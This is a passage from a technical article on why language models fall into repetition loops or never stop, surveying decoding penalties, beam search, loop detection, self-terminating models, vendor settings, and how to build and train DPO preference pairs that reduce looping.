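from that token's logit, provided that $m$ is at least the allowed length. With a multiplier of 0.8, a base of 1.75 and an allowed length of 2, the penalty is only 0.8 for a match of two tokens. It is 4.3 for five tokens and 7.5 for six, which is enough to overcome the lead in the example. If the looping span is a ten-token sentence, DRY breaks off the second copy at its seventh token. Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, describe it as reliable against verbatim loops within one text.

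DRY also has a list of "sequence breakers" that it doesn't match across, and the list often includes the line break. With that default, if `endif` is one token, DRY would do nothing about the surplus `endif` lines in Wang and colleagues' diagrams, because each line is a single word and no match reaches the allowed length of 2.

Neither method covers soft loops. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, makes this point about n-gram rules. A model can also get around a ban by slightly changing a word's spelling or form, as Paech and colleagues note, citing an earlier benchmark of banned phrases. If `endif` is banned, for example, the model could write `Endif`, which the diagram software may not accept.

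### Correct answers that need repetition

The main problem with all these penalties is that a loop and a correct answer can have identical logits. Suppose the last column of a 30-row table should read "yes" in every row, and the model correctly gives "yes" a logit of 12 and "no" a logit of 6. A frequency penalty of 0.5 acts as it did in the loop and switches the output to "no" after thirteen correct rows. The false entry looks normal, so it is harder to notice than a surplus `endif`.

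The same problem is worse for common tokens. A long answer may contain a hundred commas, and at 0.5 per occurrence the penalty on the comma then reaches 50, which effectively bans it. The frequency penalty is therefore particularly unsuitable for long reasoning, where many of the loops occur.

A sequence rule must allow the longest legitimate repeat, and nobody knows its length in advance. If `endif` and the line break are one token each, a rule against repeated 10-grams blocks the sixth `endif` line. Closing twelve nested branches requires $n$ of at least 24, which would also let a twenty-token sentence appear a second time in full. With DRY at the settings above and no sequence breakers, the penalty reaches 7.5 immediately after the fourth `endif`.

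With $n = 2$, n-gram blocking lets an article mention New York only once, because "York" can never follow "New" again. Strong penalties can also damage code, quotations and structured output with recurring field names, according to Sebastian Raschka.

In production, Wang and colleagues found that a presence penalty of 1.2 stopped the loops when their model wrote business rules in prose, but not when it wrote diagrams or lists of method calls. A correct list contains lines such as `KbAcctBindClassiPoDao:selectAll_odb2` and `KbAcctRstrctPoDao:selectAll_odb2`, and five of the six lines in one of their examples share the string `PoDao:select`. A penalty strong enough to stop a duplicate line would also push the model towards misspelling the next valid one. A repetition penalty that covers the prompt would be worse, because the model copies every correct name from the code in the prompt, so each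 name is penalized from the first line.

### Looking ahead and going back

*Beam search* leaves the logits alone and compares whole continuations. With a beam width of 5, the software keeps five partial answers, extends each of them with the possible next tokens, and keeps the five best results. The score of a partial answer is the sum of its log-probabilities:

$$\text{Score}(w_1, \dots, w_t) = \sum_{i=1}^{t} \log P(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})$$

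Wang and colleagues used a width of 5, with the temperature at 0 and the top-p and top-k filters switched off. Their explanation is that at least one candidate can stay outside the loop.

This candidate won't necessarily win, because loops consist of highly probable tokens. In the running example, suppose the rival is EOS. Choosing it lowers the log-probability by 6 points once and completes the answer. Continuing the loop lowers it by only 0.0025 points per token, so the loop scores better for about the next 2,400 tokens. Many implementations also divide the score by the length of the answer, to avoid favouring short ones. A finished answer of 300 tokens that lost 6 points at EOS then averages −0.02 per token. The loop averages about −0.0025, so it still scores better however long it runs.

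The outcome therefore depends on when the search ends. Stopping as soon as the search has found enough complete answers prevents the loop from being selected. Wang and colleagues found this option, `early_stopping`, decisive in their tests. nm-vllm's *Sampling Parameters* documents it for older versions of the engine, but the beam-search parameters that vLLM now lists include a beam width and a length penalty and no `early_stopping`. Anyone copying the recipe to a current version should check how its search ends.

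A *backtracking sampler* undoes a mistake after the fact. Paech and colleagues built one to remove overused phrases such as "voice barely above a whisper" from fiction. The software stores the probabilities at every position and scans the text after each new token. When a forbidden phrase appears, it proceeds as follows:

1. It returns to the position where the phrase began.
2. It multiplies the probability of the phrase's first token by $10^{-10s}$, where $s$ is a strength between 0 and 1.
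3. It draws again, using min-p to exclude implausible alternatives.
4. If the same token comes up anyway, it lets the phrase stand, so that the sampler doesn't get into a loop of its own.

The last step lets a story about tapestries still use the word "tapestry". A plain token ban allows no such exceptions. It can also block unrelated words. If "catatonic" consists of the tokens "cat" and "atonic", banning its first token removes every other word that begins with "cat".

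Paech and colleagues work from a list of phrases, but a loop detector could replace the list and trigger a return to the loop-entry token. This has an advantage over penalties because the lead at that point is usually much smaller than after twenty passes. Even a lead of 6 would need a strength of only about 0.3. However, the model has to regenerate everything after that position, which takes time, and the method depends on the model having a plausible alternative there.

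### Detecting a loop and stopping

The least ambitious approach is to let the loop start and then end the answer. vLLM can now do this with its `repetition_detection` setting, which is off by default. The operator sets a minimum and a maximum pattern length in tokens and the number of repeats that triggers it. For the diagrams, where the pattern is two tokens long, a count of 13 would let twelve correct `endif` lines through and end the answer at the thirteenth. LMDeploy, another serving engine, merged a related change in March 2026, *support repetition ngram logits processor* (grimoire, 2026), which forces the model to emit a stop token once repeated n-grams pass a threshold.

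Stopping a loop saves the time and money that the rest of it would have used, and leaves the user with the text generated so far. That text is usable if the answer was complete before the model began repeating it, but not if it is a half-written data file or a chain of thought that never reached an answer. For reasoning models, vLLM also has a `thinking_token_budget`, which caps the reasoning separately from the answer. Because it only counts tokens, it also limits loops that don't repeat verbatim, but it cuts off reasoning on hard problems that need more thought.

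The software around the model can also discard a looping answer and try again. If a model loops on 10% of its answers and the attempts are independent, one retry reduces this to 1%. Loops cluster by prompt, however, so retries help less than this. On a prompt that causes a loop 80% of the time, one retry still fails 64% of the time and three retries fail 41% of the time. Under greedy decoding a retry produces the same loop, so it needs a different temperature, a changed prompt or another model. If the software mistakes a good answer for a loop, that answer is lost, or at best the retry takes extra time to produce another good one.

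### Answers that never end

Non-termination without a loop requires separate treatment, since there may be no repeated tokens to penalise. Suppose that a model gives EOS a probability of 0.001 at every step. If the software draws from the full vocabulary, the chance that the answer ends within 8,192 tokens is

$$1 - 0.999^{8192} \approx 99.97\%$$

and the average answer is 1,000 tokens long. Greedy decoding never ends, because some other token always has a probability above 0.001. Min-p at 0.05 doesn't end either if the top token always has a probability above 2%, which is nearly always the case. The same holds for top-p whenever the more probable tokens already add up to the threshold.

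Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020) proved this formally in *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding*. They call a model consistent if it gives infinitely long texts a total probability of zero. This holds if the probability of EOS never falls below some fixed $\xi > 0$, because the chance of not having stopped after $t$ steps is then at most $(1-\xi)^t$, which approaches zero as $t$ grows. They call a decoding method incomplete if it excludes at least one token at each step, as greedy decoding, top-k and top-p do. Their proof constructs a consistent model that always ranks EOS last. Any method that drops the lowest-ranked token at each step can never select EOS from this model, so the output is infinite with probability 1.

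The theorem establishes only that such a model exists. To test whether this matters in practice, the researchers used trained models to continue Wikipedia text. Under greedy decoding, a small recurrent network, an older type of language model, ran past 1,500 tokens in 12.35% of its continuations, more than ten times the length of any text it had trained on. Beam search with a width of 4 reduced this rate to 0.25%, and sampling from the full vocabulary reduced it to zero. The researchers also fine-tuned the smallest version of GPT-2 on Wikipedia, and 37.91% of its greedy continuations reached a limit of 500 tokens.

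One remedy changes top-k and top-p sampling so that EOS is always among the candidate tokens. An answer can still loop for a while, but it will end eventually. If the EOS probability stays constant at 0.1%, however, the answer ends at a random point, quite possibly in the middle of a sentence. Raising the EOS logit, which vLLM allows through `logit_bias`, makes answers end sooner on average, but still at random points. Adding 3 to the logit raises the probability from 0.1% to about 2%, and the average answer then ends after 51 tokens.

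Their other remedy, the *self-terminating model*, works under greedy decoding too. It replaces the usual formula for the probability of EOS at step $t$ with

$$p_t(\text{EOS}) = 1 - \prod_{t'=0}^{t} \sigma_{t'}, \qquad 0 < \sigma_{t'} \le 1 - \varepsilon$$

The model computes a new factor $\sigma_{t'}$ at each step. Since every factor is below 1, the product of the factors shrinks and the probability of EOS rises towards 1. Once that probability passes one half, even greedy decoding must select EOS. In GPT-2 this eliminated non-termination, but perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 20.92 to 27.25.

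Choi, Cho and Lee (2022), in *A Non-monotonic Self-terminating Language Model*, suspected that the damage came from a probability that can only rise. Take the sentences "I am a boy" and "I am a boy, and you are a girl." After "boy", the model should consider stopping. Once it has written the comma, the probability of stopping should collapse. Their version allows this:

$$p_t(\text{EOS}) = (1 - \sigma_t)\bigl(1 - (1-\varepsilon)^t\bigr) + \sigma_t$$

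Here $\sigma_t$ can take any value between 0 and 1. The probability of EOS can go up and down as long as it stays above a floor of $1-(1-\varepsilon)^t$, which rises with $t$. Choi and colleagues proved that every answer still ends, and their models predicted text better than the original self-terminating models.

Both guarantees amount to a length limit inside the model. With the $\varepsilon$ of 0.0025 that Welleck and colleagues used for GPT-2, the floor passes one half after about 277 tokens, and no greedy answer can be longer. A reasoning model that needs 30,000 tokens would require an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.00002, which would let a runaway answer last just as long. Both designs also change the model's output layer and need training, so an operator can't switch them on in a server.

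### What model developers recommend

Alibaba's Qwen models are among the most widely used open models, and their documentation has addressed endless repetition for several generations. NVIDIA's *Qwen3 8B Instruct*, which reproduces the instructions for an earlier model, warns users in capital letters not to use greedy decoding in thinking mode because it can cause endless repetitions. AlphaNeural's *Qwen3 8B GGUF* reproduces similar advice for quantized versions and adds a presence penalty of 1.5. The recommended settings for thinking mode have since changed:

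| Model | Temperature | Presence penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, quantized | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 1.0 (0.6 for precise coding) | 0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1.0 | 0 |

The middle rows come from copies of the model cards, AlphaNeural's *Qwen3.5 9B* and QXA's *Qwen3.6 27B*. The last row comes from the card that Qwen published in August 2026. The models differ in size, so the table doesn't show that the newer generations loop less. For Qwen3.8 with thinking off, Qwen still recommends a presence penalty of 1.5, a temperature of 0.7, and a top-p of 0.80. It leaves the repetition penalty at 1.0 (off) whether thinking is on or off. Liquid AI calls the repetition penalty a "band-aid" that can make a model perform worse.

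For users who get endless repetition, Qwen suggests a presence penalty between 0 and 2, but warns that higher values can occasionally cause language mixing and a slight drop in performance. The mixing would be expected from the formula, because after a long stretch of English, most of the useful English tokens have been penalized, while a Chinese word with the same meaning has not appeared and so has no penalty. This may also be why the penalty is now zero in thinking mode, where the text is longest, although Qwen gives no reason for the change.

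The recommended settings don't always prevent repetition. In *Qwen/Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (and FP8) has landed*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, one user reports trying many settings on several versions of a Qwen3.6 model, starting with the official ones. A repetition penalty of 1.1 with a temperature of 0.4 seemed stable until the text reached about 30,000 tokens. The model would finish a file and start rewriting it a different way, or call the same tool with the same parameters dozens of times. This is a single report without a controlled comparison, but token penalties are poorly suited to that kind of repetition because the model repeats entire actions.

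A length limit offers little protection at the sizes Qwen now recommends. For agentic tasks (multi-step work with tools), it advises allowing up to 262,144 tokens of reasoning and another 131,072 for the final response. A loop that starts early in the reasoning could run for about 250,000 tokens unless the operator sets a lower thinking budget or turns on loop detection.

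## Building the chosen and rejected pairs

Pairs meant to fix looping should have a rejected answer that loops. That answer can come from a script, an archive or the model itself. The source matters because training reinforces any consistent difference between the chosen and rejected answers, which could be their length or opening line instead of the looping.

### Writing the loops by rule

Wang and colleagues wrote their rejected answers to a fixed pattern:

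1. They varied an example that had looped in production, so that the new examples shared its pattern without copying it.
2. They ran the model on the variants and confirmed that these looped too.
3. They took a correct answer as the chosen one.
4. They wrote four groups of rejected answers, with 2, 4, 8 or 16 repeats.

One of their pairs comes from the task of listing method calls. The printed example has eight repeats, shortened here to four:

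| Line | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `KbAcctRstrctPoDao:selectAll_odb5` | `KbAcctRstrctPoDao:selectAll_odb5` |
| 2 | `KbAcctRstrctPoDao:selectAll_odb4` | `KbAcctRstrctPoDao:selectAll_odb4` |
| 3 | `SysUtil:getInstance` | `SysUtil:getInstance` |
| 4 | `BizCommonUtil:copyProperties` | `BizCommonUtil:copyProperties` |
| 5 | `Collectors:toList` | `BizCommonUtil:copyProperties` |
| 6 | (end of answer) | `BizCommonUtil:copyProperties` |
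| 7 | | `BizCommonUtil:copyProperties` |
| 8 | | `BizCommonUtil:copyProperties` |

This recipe needs no archive, and it works even if the model loops too rarely to supply many real examples. Its weakness is that a person's idea of a loop may differ from what the model produces. That matters less here than for other faults, because after a few copies the model assigns high probability to the next one. The second step is worth adding to any recipe, since it shows that the fault comes from a type of prompt and not from one unlucky input.

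Wang and colleagues also tested how many repeats to put in the rejected answer. None of the other recipes below includes a comparison of different rejected answers. After training on pairs with two repeats, the model still looped in 5% to 8% of test cases, depending on the task. Four repeats reduced this to 2% to 4%, and eight, sixteen or a mixture reduced it to between 0% and 2%. The evidence is thin because the three tasks had only 83 test cases in total, so the worst setting produced about five loops and the best produced one or none. The figures also can't be simple counts from one run, because one task had 25 cases and a reported rate of 2%, which is half a case. Eight repeats is still a sensible default, and mixing the counts brought no visible benefit.

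### Mining an archive

Kutalev and Markoff had an archive of requests and their models' answers. They selected the requests whose answers broke their repetition rules and generated repetition-free answers to them. This gave them about 40,000 pairs based on real requests, with loops the models had actually produced.

The drawback of an archive is that other models, or older versions of the same one, may have written much of it. DPO is supposed to work best with *on-policy data*, meaning answers sampled from the model that is to be trained. Kutalev and Markoff therefore kept only pairs that their current model could plausibly have written, and they judged this by perplexity:

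$$\text{PPL}(y \mid x) = \exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Bigr)$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer. A perplexity of 1 means that the model was certain of every token. A perplexity of 10 means that it was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to pick among ten equally likely tokens. The filter works as follows:

1. The current model answers a set of requests for each type of task, such as summarising or translating.
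2. For each type, the 95th percentile of the perplexities of these answers becomes the threshold. (The maximum would let a few freak answers set the limit.)
3. A pair stays only if both of its answers fall below the threshold for their type of task.

About 7,000 of the 40,000 pairs passed for the 7-billion-parameter model, and about 6,000 passed for a 29-billion-parameter one. If the current model had written both answers in each pair, about 90% of the pairs should have passed ($0.95^2$). Only 17.5% passed for the smaller model, so most of the archive was unlike what that model would now write.

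However, the filter barely screens the looping answers, because perplexity is averaged over tokens. Suppose an answer opens with 200 very unlikely tokens, with a perplexity of 20, then loops for 2,000 tokens at a probability of 0.999 each. The perplexity of the whole answer is only 1.3, which would pass almost any threshold. A better filter would measure the rejected answer's perplexity only up to the loop-entry token, though nobody seems to have tried this.

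Kutalev and Markoff tested the filter on general preference data. In side-by-side comparisons, a model trained with DPO on 200,000 unfiltered pairs beat the original model 57 to 43 but was worse at some types of task. After they added a large public dataset and filtered the result down to 380,000 pairs, the score was 64 to 36, with slight losses on two of the ten task types. Training on only 11,000 pairs, with answers from the model itself and labels from human assessors, also gave a score of 64 to 36, with no losses. The three runs differed in their data, number of passes and, in one case, learning rate, so the filter may not account for all of the improvement. For the repetition pairs, they had no unfiltered run to compare with. The result with 11,000 pairs suggests that sampling answers from the model itself is worth the effort.

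### Sampling the model and judging the answers

Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking*, the January 2026 announcement of a small reasoning model, describes a recipe that is on-policy from the start. For each prompt, the company took six answers from the post-SFT model, five sampled with some randomness and one decoded greedily, and a language model judge scored them. The highest-scoring answer was chosen. If any answer looped, a looping answer was rejected regardless of its score. Otherwise, the lowest-scoring answer was rejected.

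Overriding the judge makes sense because a looping answer can contain a correct result, and a judge that looks mainly at correctness could easily score it well. *qwen35-9b-antidoom-qlora*, a 2026 Hugging Face model card by jiguack, reports that on 18 of 153 mathematics problems, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model found the right answer and then kept rechecking it until it hit the limit of about 32,000 tokens.

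For the same reason, the recipe needs a rule that Liquid AI doesn't state. An answer that loops must not become the chosen one, even if it scores highest. If all six answers loop, the prompt needs a good answer from another source or should be discarded.

The model looped on about 15% of representative prompts before this training. If the six answers to each prompt looped independently, 62% of prompts would produce at least one loop, but the real share is probably well below that because loops cluster by prompt. The remaining pairs train the model for general quality, so a team that already plans a round of preference training can add loop repair with little extra work. Scoring six answers per prompt is a lot of work for a team that only wants to stop the loops.

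### Several models and a reference text

Cardoso and colleagues had a reference transcription for each of their scanned pages, an advantage most teams lack. They had four fine-tuned models transcribe 23,726 pages, which gave them five versions of each page including the reference. That allows ten possible pairs per page, or 237,260 in total.

Two large models scored every version from 0 to 1,000 on completeness, precision, formatting and adherence to the required data format. After reading a sample, the researchers trusted only one of the two judges and used its average over the four criteria. They then filtered the pairs by score:

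| Score of the better version | Condition for keeping the pair |
|---|---|
| Below 800 | never kept |
| 800 to 899 | other version at least 400 lower |
| 900 or more | other version at least 200 lower |

The first rule removes pairs in which neither version is good enough to learn from. The required gaps remove pairs whose versions are too close in quality, which could give the model conflicting signals. After further checks, 49,170 pairs remained. Cardoso and colleagues deliberately kept looping transcriptions as rejected examples where they could, unless the same text was the chosen version in another pair. They report checking how sensitive the selection was to the thresholds, but not whether other thresholds would have produced a better model.

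They don't report how many of these pairs contain a loop. Their better fine-tuned models looped on roughly 1% of benchmark pages. At that rate, the 95,000 or so model transcriptions would include about a thousand loops, each of which could appear in up to four pairs. Pairs with loops therefore probably make up less than a tenth of the dataset, and most of the training is for accurate transcription.

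The pairs are only partly on-policy. Cardoso and colleagues trained five base models with DPO, but only four models supplied transcriptions, so the errors used to train at least one base model all came from other models. Looping still fell in all five, which suggests that loops are similar enough across models for examples from one to help another.

### Single tokens at the loop entry

Liquid AI's later recipe, Antidoom (July 2026), does away with whole answers. It uses Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO), a relative of DPO that trains a single token position. The software collects the data in these steps:

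1. The model answers prompts that tend to cause loops, at low temperature.
2. A detector finds the looping answers and locates the loop-entry token.
3. That token becomes the rejected one, and all the text before it becomes the prompt.
4. The model's own most probable alternatives at that position, up to 20 of them, become the chosen tokens, after a filter has removed very short ones and stray symbols.
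5. The software evens out how often each token appears on either side.

For the list of method calls, the prompt would end after the fourth line. The rejected token would be the first piece of `BizCommonUtil`, and the chosen tokens would include the first piece of `Collectors` if the model assigns it a high enough probability.

The fifth step caps the number of examples per rejected token because a few tokens start a large share of the loops. In Liquid AI's sample of about 20,000, the five most common tokens accounted for 24%. Without a cap, the training data would include thousands of examples against "the", "So" and "Wait", and Liquid AI warns that suppressing these words too strongly makes the model reason worse. Offering many chosen tokens has a similar purpose, since a single replacement could itself become overused.

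Liquid AI's pipeline stops once it has 20,000 pairs, which took about an hour on eight GPUs for a model that looped in around 10% of its answers. At that looping rate, 20,000 pairs require nearly 200,000 answers. A model that loops in 1% of its answers would need two million, so for rare loops it makes more sense to write the pairs by rule or accept a smaller set (jiguack used 5,361 pairs). Liquid AI also recommends repeating the process after training, because the repaired model may start looping from other tokens.

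The recipe is attractive because it is on-policy, needs no judge, and creates no length difference between the chosen and rejected sides. *Jais 3* (2026), which presents Arabic-centred models with 0.9 to 375 billion parameters, later used the same training method, FTPO, in a short round to remove loops that remained after SFT.

The recipe's weak point is that no one checks whether the chosen tokens, though plausible, lead to a good answer. The filter may also remove the token that is needed most. In the diagrams, the right continuation after the last necessary `endif` is often a closing brace or the `@enduml` line, which starts with a symbol. In other tasks it is EOS. Anyone using the recipe on structured output should check what the filter discards.

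Collecting pairs from a model's own loops also makes it easy to contaminate the test set. jiguack first reported results on 100 problems, 70 of which had also supplied training pairs. Accuracy rose from 54.2% to 68.0% on 153 problems that had supplied none, almost the same gain as the 61% to 75% first reported. The overlap could have distorted the result more, so it is safer to set the test prompts aside before collecting any pairs.

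### Where the two answers diverge

All the recipes that use whole answers face the same few decisions, and these follow from how DPO adds up its evidence. *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) writes the quantity inside the loss, the margin, as a sum over tokens:

$$m = \beta\Bigl[\sum_{t=1}^{L_w} a_t^w - \sum_{t=1}^{L_l} a_t^l\Bigr]$$

Here $a_t$ is the change in the log-probability of token $t$ relative to the reference model, and $L_w$ and $L_l$ are the lengths of the chosen and rejected answers. If both answers begin with the same $k$ tokens, the first $k$ terms are identical and cancel, so training acts only on the tokens that follow.

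In the list of method calls, the first four lines cancel, so the comparison begins where the loop does. In Wang and colleagues' diagram pair, almost nothing cancels, because the rejected diagram has a title in its second line and the chosen one doesn't. The model can increase the margin by avoiding titles, which has nothing to do with looping. The rejected diagram also has eight open branches when the `endif` lines begin, so the first eight `endif` lines are correct, but the loss lowers their probability along with that of the surplus ones.

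A pair that diverges at the loop is easy to make from a real failure by cutting the looping answer just before the loop-entry token, sampling several continuations from the model, and keeping one that ends properly. On a hard problem, the model may not produce such a continuation, as happened when Pipis and colleagues restarted a student model just before a loop. A stronger model would then have to write the ending, and the chosen answer would no longer be on-policy.

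Cutting at the first verbatim repeat also teaches the model nothing about the text before it, even if the model had already been restating the same idea for two pages. For reasoning models, it may be better to cut where the restating starts. None of these teams compared early and late cuts, so the case for either rests only on the formula.

### How each answer ends

When a model gets stuck in a loop, its answer ends because it reaches the length limit, so it has no EOS token. Some training software automatically adds one to every answer. The rejected answer then ends in EOS, and DPO teaches the model not to stop after repeating itself, which is the opposite of the goal.

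A single EOS token in a rejected response can receive a larger push than hundreds of loop tokens combined. When training lowers the log-probability of a token that has probability $p$, the push on that token's logit is proportional to $1-p$. A hundred loop tokens, each with a probability of 0.999, receive a combined push of 0.1. An EOS token with a probability of 0.001 receives 0.999, about ten times as much.

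Answers written by rule need care because they end after a set number of repeats, so the software can treat them as complete. If Wang and colleagues' software added EOS to their rule-written answers, the pairs with two repeats would have discouraged stopping early in a loop, when stopping is most useful. This might partly explain why those pairs worked worst, but it's only a guess.

The chosen answer needs its EOS, because that token teaches the model to stop. Truncation is the usual way to lose it. Cardoso and colleagues, for example, truncated training inputs above 8,192 tokens. A chosen answer that runs past such a limit loses its ending, and the model learns to prefer an answer that breaks off mid-sentence with no EOS. Dropping these pairs is safer than truncating them. Truncating rejected loops does no harm as long as the software doesn't add an EOS at the cut.

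Some evidence suggests that preference training can make a model worse at stopping. *TD-DPO* (2026), a study on making models less sycophantic in conversations about autism care, measured the probability of EOS from the point where the reference answer ended. It was consistently lower after ordinary DPO than after SFT alone, and a modified version of DPO mostly restored it. The study's pairs were unrelated to loops, and the experiment doesn't isolate the handling of EOS as the cause. The rules above about where EOS belongs follow from the loss and remain untested for loop repair. They are easy to follow, though, and a processed pair can be checked in a minute by printing the last few tokens of both answers along with the loss mask.

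### Length

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that DPO sums the log-probabilities of all the tokens in an answer instead of averaging them. With a very long rejected loop, the loss can therefore fall while each token's probability barely changes. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, raising $\sigma$ to 0.9 takes a difference of about 22. Spread over 2,000 rejected tokens, that is 0.011 per token, which lowers a probability of 0.99 to about 0.98, so the loop would continue almost as before. Over 30 tokens, the same difference is 0.73 per token, which cuts each probability roughly in half. Training won't spread the change evenly in practice, but this is a good reason to trim a rejected loop to a handful of repeats.

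The other danger is that the model learns to be brief. If the chosen answer is always the shorter one, the model can tell the two apart by length without learning to avoid loops. In Wang and colleagues' third sample pair, on business rules, the chosen answer has two main rules and a few sub-rules, while the rejected one has more than twenty additional sub-rules before the repetition starts. A model could learn from this pair that detail is bad. In their diagram pair, though, the chosen answer is longer than the rejected one as printed.

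Models can learn to treat length as a sign of quality. In Kutalev and Markoff's general preference data, the better answer was the longer one in 56% to 78% of pairs, depending on the task. They trained a separate preference model to score answers and compared its choices with those of human assessors. For summaries, the model agreed with the assessors in 72% of cases when the better summary was longer, but in only 34% when it was shorter. This result comes from a scoring model that learned to favour long answers. It doesn't test DPO on loops, where the bias would be towards short answers. No team has published a test of whether its results change when its loop pairs are matched for length.

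Trimming the loops removes most of the length difference between chosen and rejected answers. Adding pairs in which a long, complete answer beats a short, incomplete one also helps. Liquid AI's sampled pairs may already include some of these, because the judge can pick the longer answer when none of the answers to a prompt loop.

### When the repetitive answer is the right one

Detection errors do more damage in training data than in a measurement, because each false alarm teaches the model to avoid a good answer. Suppose 2% of a model's answers loop, and a detector catches 95% of these but also flags 1% of the good answers. Of every 10,000 answers, it flags 190 loops and 98 good answers, so about a third of the rejected answers are good. If it flagged 5% of the good answers, they would outnumber the loops among the rejected answers by more than two to one.

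Cardoso and colleagues' scores offer some protection against this, since a correct but repetitive transcription should score high and so not be rejected. Liquid AI's recipe lacks this safeguard because it rejects any looping answer whatever its score, so it depends entirely on the detector. With mined or sampled pairs, it's worth reading a hundred rejected answers before training, and using a parser wherever the task has one.

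Even with correct labels, a dataset can teach the model to avoid all repetition if only the rejected answers contain any. For example, a correct transcription of a contents page may need dozens of dots between a chapter title and its page number. One of the loops that Cardoso and colleagues print starts in such a row and continues for line after line of dots. A useful pair would have the dots in both answers, which would differ in where the dots stop. Similarly, Wang and colleagues' chosen diagram contains several consecutive `endif` lines, all of which are necessary.

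A stronger measure is to include pairs in which the chosen answer is the more repetitive one. For the diagrams, the chosen answer could close twelve branches with twelve `endif` lines, and the rejected one could stop after five. None of the five recipes describes adding such pairs on purpose, and nobody has measured how many a dataset would need.

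## Training: what the loss does to a loop, and how it goes wrong

Training on finished pairs is quick, taking Wang and colleagues about four hours per task on four GPUs. What the model learns depends on how hard the DPO loss pushes on each token, which varies greatly within a looping answer.

### The gradient and its weight

Training changes the model's weights in small steps that lower the loss. For one pair, the loss is $-\log\sigma(m)$, where $m$ is the margin:

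$$m = \beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]$$

The derivative of $-\log\sigma(m)$ with respect to $m$ is $-\sigma(-m)$. The reference model is frozen, so only the log-probabilities of the model in training depend on $\theta$. The chain rule then gives the gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\bigl[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\bigr]$$

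A step against this gradient raises the chosen answer's probability and lowers the rejected one's. The pair's weight, $\sigma(-m)$, starts at one half and shrinks as the margin grows, so pairs that the model already separates well hardly affect training. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight can cause the model to degenerate.

The log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, and each token acts on the logits at its own position. For token $i$ and the logit of any token $k$,

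$$\frac{\partial \log p_i}{\partial z_k} = [k = i] - p_k$$

where the bracket is 1 if $k$ is the same token as $i$ and 0 otherwise. The push on a token's own logit is therefore proportional to $1 - p_i$. If the loop-entry token has a probability of 0.4, this factor is 0.6. For a token deep in the loop, with a probability of 0.999, it is 0.001. It takes 600 such tokens to match the push on the entry token, so the inside of the loop barely moves at first.

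Training software usually logs $\beta\Delta(y_w)$ and $\beta\Delta(y_l)$ as the "rewards" of the chosen and rejected answers, along with the margin between them and the accuracy, which is the share of pairs with a positive margin. These numbers all measure change since the start of training, so you can't tell from them whether the loop is still the model's most probable continuation.

### A loop of 2,000 tokens

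Suppose the rejected answer is a loop of 2,000 tokens, each with a probability of 0.999, and $\beta$ is 0.1. Suppose also that the chosen answer's probability doesn't change and the drop spreads evenly over the rejected tokens. The table compares this loop with one trimmed to 20 tokens.

| Margin | Weight of the pair | Probability per token, 2,000-token loop | Probability per token, 20-token loop |
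|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| 1 | 27% | 0.994 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 12% | 0.989 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 0.974 | 0.08 |

A margin of 5 means that the log-probability of the rejected answer has fallen by 50. The pair's weight is then 0.7%, so it has almost stopped contributing. In the long loop, the drop is only 0.025 per token, and greedy decoding still picks the loop token every time. Random sampling would exit a ten-token loop after about four passes instead of about 100, which helps but doesn't solve the problem. In the short loop, the drop is 2.5 per token. The loop token's probability is then 0.08, so almost any plausible alternative is more likely, and the loop breaks.

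Lowering a token's probability from 0.999 to 0.5 reduces its log-probability by 0.69. With these settings, a margin of 5 is enough to do this for about 72 tokens, or eight copies of a nine-token line.

Real training doesn't spread the drop evenly, as this example does. The loop-entry token and the first few repeats have lower probabilities, so they move more than the rest. That makes the example too pessimistic, since an answer that never enters the loop doesn't need to leave it. The example also treats the tokens as independent, although all positions share the same weights. Duan and colleagues found that a model's internal states are nearly identical from one pass of a loop to the next, so small pushes from hundreds of passes probably add up. Even with both effects, a pair can have a large margin and an accuracy of 100% while the model still loops. Logging the average probability of the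 tokens inside the rejected loop checks for this directly.

### When the chosen answer loses probability too

In practice, the chosen answer's probability rarely stays fixed. If the log-probability of the chosen answer falls by 20 and that of the rejected one by 70, the margin is again 5, and the loss is as low as if only the rejected answer's log-probability had fallen. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this fall in the chosen answer's probability *likelihood displacement*. In the training logs, both rewards fall below zero while the margin keeps rising.

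In *Minor DPO reject penalty to increase training robustness*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) show logs with this pattern for four values of $\beta$ between 0.02 and 0.2. They point out that $\beta$ restrains the difference between the two changes, not the changes themselves. A larger $\beta$ kept both rewards closer to zero in their runs, but only indirectly, by making the weight fade sooner.

Razin and colleagues call the displacement benign if the lost probability goes to answers as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse answers. They produced the catastrophic kind with a single prompt and answers of one token each. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell by as much as 0.84 on average over ten runs, from 0.85 to 0.01. Much of the lost probability went to "Yes".

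They explain this using the vectors that represent the model's output tokens. DPO pushes the model's internal state along the difference between the vectors for "No" and "Never". Because those vectors are similar, most of their shared negative meaning cancels, and what remains may point towards an unrelated or opposite word.

For longer answers, the researchers derived a similarity score, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES):

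$$\text{CHES}(y_w, y_l) = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \lVert H_w \rVert^2$$

$H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the model's internal states over all positions of the chosen and rejected answers, and the angle brackets denote the inner product. The researchers trained on groups of 512 pairs from a public preference dataset, with a different score for each group. The chosen answers lost more probability in groups with higher scores.

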